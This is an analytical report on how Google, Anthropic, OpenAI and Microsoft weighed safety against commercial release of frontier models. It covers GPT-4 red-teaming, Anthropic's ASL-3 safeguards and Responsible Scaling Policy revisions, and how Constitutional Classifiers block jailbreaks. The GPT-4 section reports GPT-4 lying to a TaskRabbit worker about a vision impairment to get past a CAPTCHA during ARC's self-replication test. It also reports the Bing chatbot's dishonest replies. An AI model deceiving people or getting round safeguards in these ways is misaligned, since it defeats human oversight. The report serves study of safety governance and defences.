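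Concern for Google's reputation explains the refusals at least as well. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after users got it to praise Hitler, and some Google employees feared a repeat. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives worried about Google's image and its search advertising, which brought in most of parent company Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. In December 2022, after ChatGPT appeared, executives told staff that releasing such models too quickly could damage the brand, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company had considered releasing a version in May 2022 and dropped the idea when his views became controversial internally. Google disputes his claims about LaMDA, and he is not a neutral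 witness, but avoiding embarrassment is a plausible motive.

Product quality is harder to separate from safety. LaMDA sometimes made things up, such as restaurants that did not exist. A company whose business depends on reliable search results would want to fix that even without ethics staff, and a safety reviewer would also object to it. The refusals alone do not show which concern mattered more.

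Google announced its chatbot Bard, built partly on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology. Google said that it often reassesses its conditions for release and that, with so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. LaMDA had become safer and more accurate by then, so the earlier objections may have weakened, but competition almost certainly determined the date. Google had kept its chatbots from the public for about three years while no rival had a popular one, and it announced Bard about ten weeks after a rival did.

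Google's caution lost it staff and its lead. Pichai's attempt to keep the two engineers shows that he saw the risk of losing them and accepted it rather than promise a launch. In 2024 Google rehired both men as part of a deal to license Character's technology, for which it paid about $2.7 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal, or roughly 1% of Alphabet's 2022 revenue. The sum is a poor measure of what Google lost through its refusals, because it also covered a technology licence and ChatGPT had made such researchers much more valuable. It also excludes whatever Google lost by letting OpenAI get to the public first.

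Google's leaders could not have known in 2020 how costly it would be to keep their chatbot from the public. They may well have thought that releasing it would cost more, since an unreliable chatbot could have harmed a very profitable search business.

### The unreleased Claude of 2022

Anthropic's case is almost the reverse, because its chief executive says he knew he might be giving up a fortune. Most of the detail comes from his later statements, but the company had already described the decision in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to prioritise using it for safety research over deploying it publicly. It said it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic gave this account while explaining that it published little of its work on making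 models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress in the field.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has since given a more dramatic account in *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for Time, which drew on interviews with him and nine senior employees. In this version, Anthropic had just finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, and the team was in awe of it. Amodei knew a release could bring fame and money, but he feared starting a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems, so he chose to continue internal safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

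Amodei told the story again on a podcast in February 2026. NDTV quoted him as saying Anthropic had worried about starting "an arms race" that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. He also called the choice "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

These accounts differ slightly on when Claude was ready, but they agree that Anthropic had a working model before ChatGPT and chose not to release it. The motive is less certain. All three accounts date from after ChatGPT's success, when Anthropic had good reason to present the decision as a sacrifice and as evidence of its sincerity. But the 2023 statement, written when the company was far less prominent, already connects the decision to a wish not to speed up the field, so Amodei did not invent this motive for later audiences. It is also consistent with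 a second-hand report in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic’s Core Views on AI Safety*, where a participant recalled hearing from an employee that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front in capabilities but not lead, to avoid accelerating a race.

Anthropic also had practical reasons to wait. It had about 50 employees and less money than any other company building frontier models, so it might have struggled to run a chatbot for millions of people. None of the accounts gives this as a reason, but companies may be less willing to discuss their limitations than their principles. Anthropic might have delayed Claude even if nobody there had feared a race.

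Perrigo estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, which is plausible. Investors later valued the company at $183 billion, according to the headline of Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. If being first would have made Anthropic just 2% more valuable, waiting cost its shareholders about $3.7 billion. But according to the same headline, the focus on safety has helped Anthropic win business customers. If the unreleased Claude contributed 2% to the company's value through its reputation, that gain would offset the loss. Nobody knows either percentage, but in 2022 Amodei could be far surer of the loss than of the gain.

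He compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. In the formula from the GPT-2 case, a careless company then does better both against a careful rival (*c* > *a*) and against a careless one (*d* > *b*). It follows that

*pc* + (1 − *p*)*d* > *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

for every probability *p* that the rival is careful. However much Amodei trusted OpenAI, releasing Claude would have paid better, whereas modest trust in others had been enough to justify withholding GPT-2. A company that holds back in a true prisoner's dilemma must care about something other than these payoffs, or expect a reward that they leave out.

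Withholding the model did not prevent the race. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected it was the right decision but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Anthropic did release later models, including Claude 3 in March 2024, which was by some measures the most capable public model at the time.

This is the best evidence from these years that a frontier developer knowingly gave up a large commercial opportunity for safety. But it mostly shows what can happen when the people worried about safety run the company, so it is poor evidence of what an internal safety team can achieve. Perrigo presents the decision as Amodei's own, whereas the 2023 statement attributes it to the company and Amodei said on the podcast that "we" made it. None of these accounts mentions an employee having to talk the leaders into it. Amodei had left OpenAI with colleagues who shared his values, so he probably heard much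 advice in favour of caution, but he seems to have needed little persuading.

### GPT-4 between training and release

While Anthropic was deciding what to do with Claude, OpenAI had a stronger model, GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and released on 14 March 2023. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report it published with the model, that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch.

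OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and disinformation to try to get dangerous help from early versions of GPT-4. OpenAI used their findings to decide what to fix and test next. One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the scientific literature and chemical catalogues. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found similar compounds that were for sale, and the tester ordered one. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. Someone could have used the same method to find substitutes for a dangerous compound.

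The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could survive and spread on its own. Its researchers put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. They studied whether this system, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, make further copies and protect itself. In one task, GPT-4 asked a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. Overall, ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself.

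But ARC never tested the version that OpenAI released, which could read longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), as a determined attacker with a stolen copy might. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require testing the released version and fine-tuning it. ARC called the testing so far insufficient, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*.

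As part of this work, OpenAI used a copy of GPT-4 to grade the model's answers using written rules for classifying them, for example as clear refusals, evasive refusals or forbidden content. It then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. GPT-4 answered requests for forbidden content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Given a standard set of provocative sentence openings, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

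Many of the improvements also made GPT-4 a better product. It scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements about the world and 29 points higher at not inventing things when working from a given text. The early version had refused too many innocent requests, which would have annoyed customers. A LessWrong post, *GPT-4′s release was delayed by ~8 months*, suggested that the wait might be how long it took to make the model useful, with safety testing done alongside and adding little delay. OpenAI has not published a breakdown that would settle this. Because the safety and product work overlapped, safety probably does not account for all six months and could account for much less.

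The outside testing was cheap. The testers each worked 10 to 40 hours, and most of those the Financial Times (2023) interviewed earned about $100 an hour. At that rate, 50 people would have cost between $50,000 and $200,000. The delay would have cost OpenAI much more if GPT-4 had been its only product. But in November 2022, the company launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, which won it the public's attention while GPT-4 was still in testing. ChatGPT's users also flagged false answers, which OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

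OpenAI also had evidence in favour of waiting longer. One of its stated reasons for the six-month wait was that it feared speeding up a race in which companies would lower their safety standards. It recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect this risk. They predicted that delaying by another six months would reduce it, as would a quieter publicity campaign than GPT-3's. OpenAI released the model in March without the extra delay. It had not asked the forecasters to weigh the benefits of an earlier launch, so it did not necessarily reject their advice. But the extra delay would have had a clear downside for the company, which chose not to wait even though its own research showed a safety benefit.

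OpenAI's safety and policy staff probably deserve credit for the breadth of the testing, since a company that only wanted a polished product would have had little reason to consult nuclear specialists or forecasters. It is unclear whether they also delayed the launch, as there is no known instance of staff getting the leaders to postpone a date they had set.

### The early test in Bing

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, may have given some people access to GPT-4 long before March 2023. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models before their release. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them for GPT-4.

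In a 2024 New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished, former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a serious lapse. In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, he said, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. A Microsoft spokesman disputed this, telling the Times that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had approved it.

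A second former employee, Rosie Campbell, later supported the central claim. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she testified in Musk's case against OpenAI that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and neither he nor Campbell worked at Microsoft. Still, the two former insiders agree, and Campbell testified in court, so Microsoft probably did breach the process.

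OpenAI warned its partner Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (2023), which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. Microsoft went ahead anyway in February 2023. Users soon received insulting, dishonest and sulky replies from the chatbot, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Microsoft had probably seen warning signs, since The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* dates the tests in India and Indonesia to November 2022.

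These events mean that GPT-4 was kept from the public for less time than OpenAI's launch date suggests. By Microsoft's account, people could use technology based on the model in early 2023, weeks before OpenAI's launch. If Kokotajlo and Campbell are right, some users in India had access to it about three months after training ended, while OpenAI's outside experts were still looking for dangers in it. Campbell testified that the model itself was not a huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents as the technology became more powerful.

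## Anthropic's decision to activate stronger safeguards, May 2025

In the earlier cases, developers decided how cautious to be when a model was finished and the pressure to release it was greatest. In September 2023 Anthropic tried to settle part of that question in advance with the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In it, the company publicly promised that it would neither build nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its protections kept the risk acceptable. The policy's first serious test came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any earlier Claude model.

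### Thresholds, protections and who decides

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) links capability levels to sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each set includes deployment protections, which make it hard for users to misuse a model, and security protections, which make it hard to steal the model's weights, the parameters someone would need to run a copy elsewhere. Every Claude model before Opus 4 had run under ASL-2. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force that May, listed four capability thresholds. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

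| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic had to apply |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | ASL-3 deployment and security protections |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 protections, which Anthropic had not yet specified |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that it had contained the risks of misalignment |
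| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security |

Anthropic first checks whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one it tested thoroughly. If so, testers must show that the model is unlikely to reach any of the thresholds. If they cannot, the company must act as though the model had passed the threshold, by applying the ASL-3 protections and checking that the model does not need ASL-4. If the protections are not ready, it must promptly find some other way to reduce the risk.

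The responsible scaling officer, a member of staff, runs this process. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts and oversees whether the safety work gets enough resources. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough, so safety staff supply the evidence but these two decide how to act on it. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to hold the company accountable. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously. In May 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a founder and the chief scientist, who had taken the role the previous October.

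Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce its safeguards policy. Perrigo pointed out in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (Time, 2025) that the company judged its own compliance and risked only its reputation if it broke the policy.

### How the rule helps insiders

Safety staff at most companies have to show that a danger is real before colleagues will accept an expensive remedy. The RSP reversed this burden of proof. An ordinary company might add safeguards only if the evidence showed a high probability that a model was dangerous without them. Under the RSP, Anthropic had to add them unless its testers could show that this probability was low. If the evidence left the probability somewhere in between, the safety team would get the safeguards at Anthropic but not at the ordinary company.

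Opus 4 fell into this gap and remained there. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that more than nine months after the activation, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A safety team that had to prove the danger could not have done so in May 2025 or by the following February.

The rule also helped coordinate a growing company. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and advised the responsible scaling officer. He said that many departments had to cooperate before the company could resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Engineers had to build filters into the systems that serve the model and keep them cheap to run. Others dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure partner companies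 offering Claude used the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. They could see from the policy that the company's leaders had publicly adopted the goal, and the officer met regularly with the departments involved.

Anthropic also had to justify its safeguards in writing, and it published a redacted version of that justification as its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Karnofsky recalled that when colleagues later proposed changing a filter or granting an exemption, someone often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. An employee can raise that objection without proving that the change is dangerous.

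Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the RSP. He is not neutral, but his praise for this part of the policy is more credible because he criticised much of the rest and wrote that he was unsure whether jailbreak resistance deserved all the effort it received.

### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under the ordinary ASL-2 protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for these protections to suffice, but it had improved on some tests that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. The company expected a model at or near the threshold to follow soon.

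After that launch, Anthropic decided to apply stronger safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice running them. The decision let staff build them while the model was still in development. If staff had waited for the model's test results, each further week of work might have delayed a finished product by a week.

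Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tests, including tasks about acquiring a virus. It also behaved more worryingly in sessions with experts and was better at using tools over many steps. Some outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

Anthropic also ran "uplift" trials, which measured how much a version of the model without safeguards could help a novice trying to make a biological weapon, compared with Google searches or earlier models. Biosecurity experts graded the results. Kaplan told Perrigo that performance with Opus 4 was "significantly greater" than with either alternative. He said the company's modelling suggested a novice might be able to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. On whether the model was dangerous, he said, "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't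 rule it out".

Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it launched Opus 4 on 22 May. It did not apply the new protections to Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model announced at the same time. Sonnet 4's results had improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold. The company also concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

Anthropic described the step in its announcement as a precaution and reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. But the company had less choice than "precaution" suggests, because its own rule required it to apply the protections or reduce the risk another way once its testers could not show that the model was safely below the threshold. It could mainly choose whether to start early and how much evidence to require before it considered a model safe.

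The ASL-3 deployment safeguards relied mainly on classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Kaplan said Anthropic was focusing on weapons that might cause something like a pandemic, not trying to block every weapon that could kill people. This narrower focus limited how many legitimate customers the filters would annoy.

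### The security measures

A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without any filters or monitoring. ASL-3 security was meant to stop hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies and some of the company's own employees from getting a copy. It was not meant to stop governments that specifically targeted Anthropic. The company introduced more than 100 new controls, most of them already common at other security-conscious companies.

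The least familiar control limits how fast data can leave the computing systems that hold the weights. It takes advantage of the size of the files. If a set of weights has size *S* and data can leave at rate *r*, copying it takes at least

*t* = *S* / *r*.

If the weights took up one terabyte, a thief could remove them in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A limit of 10 megabits per second would stretch that to more than nine days, giving the security team much longer to notice and block the transfer. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time until a thief could hardly remove the weights undetected. To set any limit, staff first had to find out what data normally left the company's systems and why, which also made suspicious transfers easier to spot.

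Other controls changed how employees worked. Anyone who needed access to the weights had to confirm their identity with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expired automatically. Company laptops ran only approved software, so engineers could not use a new program until it was approved. Some changes to sensitive code needed additional reviewers and a cryptographic signature showing who had made them.

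Shlegeris's ten isolated employees could not have imposed these measures, because the measures interfere with the work of colleagues who may not care about the risk. Anthropic tried to keep the burden small by using Claude to help review routine code changes. It reported that the new review rules did not significantly slow its engineers, but it has published no measurements of the time lost. In the same report, it listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks, which suggests that some work did not yet fit the rules.

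Karnofsky thought the limits on outgoing data were a reasonable bet, but he worried that the company's focus on them and on protecting the model weights had led it to neglect many small, unexciting improvements that would have made it more secure overall.

### Was it expensive?

Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year when Opus 4 came out, according to Perrigo. Anthropic argued that the RSP gave it a financial reason to finish its safeguards on time, since it might lose customers if the policy prevented a release. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan said earlier that month, while the company was completing the protections. He thought other companies might be more willing to follow if Anthropic could restrain itself without hurting its business.

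These remarks describe an attempt to limit the safeguard's burden. No public record shows that Anthropic delayed Opus 4 to finish the protections. Looking back on the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had introduced ASL-3 unilaterally and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

Security staff were one measurable cost. Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to require 5% to 10% of its employees, and in May 2025 it reported 5.2%. If the company had 1,000 employees and each security worker cost $300,000 a year, those 52 people would cost $15.6 million, or just under 0.8% of $2 billion in revenue. This estimate overstates the cost of the new standard, because a company with such valuable software would employ many security staff anyway. In 2024 Anthropic had put the share working in security-related areas at about 8%. The number of people may have risen as the company grew, but the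 standard did not require Anthropic to devote a larger share of its workforce to security than before.

Much of the work was also under way long before Opus 4. When Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, it noted that many of the security measures were already in place. These measures protected trade secrets as well as the public. In an early forum debate, *The security conditions could trigger a pause all on their own*, one participant had conceded that the security conditions were not cheap, but argued that they were a checklist of things Anthropic planned to do anyway. The participant could not imagine the company failing to complete the checklist and having to stop.

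The other large burdens were the computing power the classifiers used and the harmless requests they blocked. Before the launch, Anthropic expected the computing cost to be moderate. Apart from these, ASL-3 took a good deal of staff time and management attention, which the company's leaders certainly noticed, but no one has documented a large loss of revenue or of Anthropic's lead over its rivals. ASL-3 is stronger evidence against the claim that insiders win only trivial measures than against the claim that they win only measures the company can easily bear.

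### Whose achievement was it?

Several groups of employees deserve credit, along with the policy's outside designers and the leaders who adopted it. Researchers developed the classifiers, and Karnofsky wrote that they prioritized this work largely because of the RSP. Red-teamers inside and outside the company produced the evidence about Opus 4. The responsible scaling officer and his advisers kept the departments working towards the same goal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, made the final decision with the officer.

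"Internal advocacy" describes this decision poorly if it means employees persuading reluctant leaders. The founders already cared about the risk, and Kaplan, the decision's main public defender, was both a founder and the officer responsible for the policy. No account describes an executive who wanted to release Opus 4 under ASL-2 and had to give way. The leaders could also have changed the policy if they had wanted to.

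This case fits the report's subject better if getting a developer to adopt safeguards includes persuading colleagues. Founders who care about a risk cannot supervise every engineer, sales team and partner. According to Karnofsky, the likely alternative was that some people would have prioritized the safeguards and others would not, leaving the model easy to jailbreak. Staff probably did little to make Anthropic want strong protection but a lot to put it in place. The RSP let them use the founders' authority in meetings the founders did not attend.

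### The dispute over the security standard

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to achieve. The previous version of the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a hostile government. The version of 14 May also excluded any "sophisticated" insider, defined as someone who has access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop such a person from stealing the model.

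Critics objected that a company should not lower a safety standard just before it has to meet it. They suspected that the exclusion covered a large share of technical staff, although Anthropic had not published a number. They also argued that the exclusion weakened protection against outsiders, because criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. Some thought the timing suggested that Anthropic had already concluded that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and found that it could not meet the old standard, in which case it might briefly have broken its own policy. The public evidence does not settle this. Anthropic may have had temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep.

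Anthropic called the change a minor revision. It explained in the policy's changelog that the danger at the CBRN-3 level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which reliably defeats the safeguards across a whole subject, than through theft, so the few employees capable of stealing the weights made little difference to the risk. At the AI R&D-4 level, the main worry was that AI systems would sabotage work inside the company, which also did not depend on theft. The argument about CBRN-3 is reasonable if thieves would keep the model to themselves, but weaker if the stolen weights end up online, where anyone could use them without a filter.

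Karnofsky later disclosed that employees had disagreed about what ASL-3 was meant to achieve. Some believed it was supposed to stop even a skilled engineer with authorised access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available, while others believed it did not cover such people. He thought Anthropic probably met the easier standard even without the limits on outgoing data. On that reading, the rule required little that was difficult, and the limits, which were the company's most original security measure, went beyond what it required.

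The wording caused another argument later in 2025. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, pointed out that Anthropic runs Claude in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, while its policy promised protection against corporate spies. He argued that a team with an executive's backing at one of these companies could probably extract the weights from machines it could physically access. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the cloud. Karnofsky replied that the May revision put this threat out of scope, since people at cloud companies who had access to the machines also counted as insiders.

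Habryka thought that almost nobody outside Anthropic would read the word that way. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers he had consulted expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, but promised to argue for clearer wording. Habryka did not consider Anthropic's security especially reckless, but he complained that the company had promised more than it was doing. The dispute shows how much a safeguard can depend on one undefined word that only the developer has the authority to interpret.

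Anthropic had also dropped a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would always know what the next step required. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) reported that the company launched Opus 4 without defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and denied that the company could change its commitments at will, citing the role of the board and the Trust. Anthropic added that it had defined the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4. But it had not published the detailed warning tests it had originally promised.

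### The 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of the RSP and removed the policy's most demanding promise. The old version implied that the company would stop developing or deploying models if it could not keep their risks acceptable. In the new one, Anthropic committed to a list of measures regardless of what its competitors did, and presented more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Security strong enough to resist theft by the most capable states became one of these recommendations.

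The old promise always had an exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

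Anthropic gave three reasons for the revision. First, it had found that models could approach a threshold without anyone being able to tell whether they had passed it, so reaching one did not produce the evidence needed to persuade governments and rivals to act. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the higher-level protections alone. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intention. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), an executive also argued that it made no sense to make commitments alone while "competitors are blazing ahead".

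Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave another reason. The leaders saw a reasonable chance that Anthropic's models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to provide the required protection by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have severely damaged the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable judgement so far, but he expected the pressure to grow.

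This is a serious weakness in the kind of rule that had worked in May 2025. The burden of proof helps safety staff only if the people judging the evidence are willing to find against the company. The more the company would lose by adopting a safeguard, the more tempted they are to decide that the model does not need it. For Opus 4, finding against the company meant running filters and security measures that were nearly ready, but for a later model it might have meant giving up the company's place among the leading developers.

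Karnofsky, one of the insiders who did most to make the old rule work, had been pushing to replace it since February 2025, three months before the ASL-3 activation. He had concluded that safety staff should seek the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", because large sacrifices for modest benefits would turn colleagues against safety work. This view is close to Shlegeris's picture of an efficient developer with a limited safety budget.

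Many people outside the company had relied on the promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Another wrote that people had chosen careers because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a first attempt to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specific examples of people making important plans because of such a promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers considered the commitments broken and now expected Anthropic to do nothing for safety that would seriously interfere with its business.

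Williams and Freund reacted badly at first but became more favourable. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise it would not honour. They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any protection already in use. They still worried that a pause had lost its value as a credible warning, and that other developers would copy the weaker promises but not the new reporting requirements.

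The protections activated in May 2025 have lasted better than the rule that led to them. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic committed to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections, which it had originally called provisional. It would still delay a model in some circumstances, for example if it had a clear lead in developing AI that could automate its own research and could not make a strong argument that the risk was contained. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

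Safety staff now have less power to stop a release by default but more opportunity to demand an explanation. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify those risks. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors create anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to read the full text. Now at least 200 employees must receive it, and other employees get a version with minimal redactions.

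Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but it no longer threatens to stop work if it misses one. Employees have debated whether this will motivate the company as strongly as the old policy did. Karnofsky considers the question open but is fairly optimistic. In his experience, the old policy worked mainly because everyone knew that the leaders had publicly endorsed a goal and that anyone who endangered it would meet resistance. He says the policy never made people sacrifice all their other objectives.

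## How the deployment classifiers work and what they have cost, 2025 to 2026

The deployment classifiers that Anthropic turned on with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 grew out of research its safeguards team had published four months earlier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how to build them. The researchers did the work to meet Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

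The classifiers mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole subject. Occasional lapses were less of a concern because a novice trying to make a weapon must complete many technical steps, cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and so needs detailed, reliable help with nearly all of them.

### From written rules to a filter

The method starts with a list of rules in ordinary English, which Anthropic calls a constitution. It lists content that the filter should block, such as advice on acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and content that it should allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry or common medications. The researchers found the list of allowed content essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

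They then give the rules to a language model that has not been trained to refuse requests. It writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and reword these examples to get more, and they add attacks generated by a model and harmless material from outside contractors. Nobody has to collect real requests from weapon-makers, and when a new danger appears, the team can edit the rules and generate new examples.

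The team trains two classifiers on this material, both of them language models adapted for the purpose. The input classifier judges the request. The output classifier follows the answer as the main model writes it. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If *pₜ* is the estimate after *t* tokens, the system cuts off the answer as soon as

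*pₜ* > *θ*,

where *θ* is a threshold that the developer sets. Users can start reading at once because nothing has to wait for a check on the finished text. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, so a developer can always get more protection by annoying more customers.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

The researchers set up their prototype to be as hard to break as possible. Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 a report. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards provided. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

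None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and only nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, even the most successful participant answered only six questions across all of their reports. Most of the protection came from the classifiers. On a sample of prompts from the contest, a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer about 16% of the time, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

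Sharma and colleagues argued that partial success would not help a novice much. In a simplified version of their reasoning, an attacker needs *N* answers and gets each one with probability *q*, so the chance of getting them all is

*P* = *qᴺ*.

If *q* is 0.6, the best participant's rate, an attacker would complete a ten-step process about 0.6% of the time and a twenty-step process about once in 27,000 attempts. The chance would be higher if partial answers helped, the attacker could look up some steps elsewhere, or one success made the next more likely.

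The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for any company to sell it. For the next version, the researchers used smaller classifiers, expanded the list of permitted uses and recalibrated the thresholds. They tested this version with rules about chemical weapons only. The classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. They raised the refusal rate on real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

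The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations and represents only about 19 extra refusals, so chance could easily have moved it by a third. It also depends heavily on how much the rules cover. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader rules from the contest, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic, more than four times the earlier figure.

### The 2026 successor

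A year later, Anthropic's researchers had a design that needed much less computing. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote that the earlier system's refusals and computing requirements had limited its practical use. They had also found weaknesses that came from judging requests and answers separately, so they first built a single classifier that evaluates each answer together with the request. It was harder to get around but needed 50% more computing than the system it replaced.

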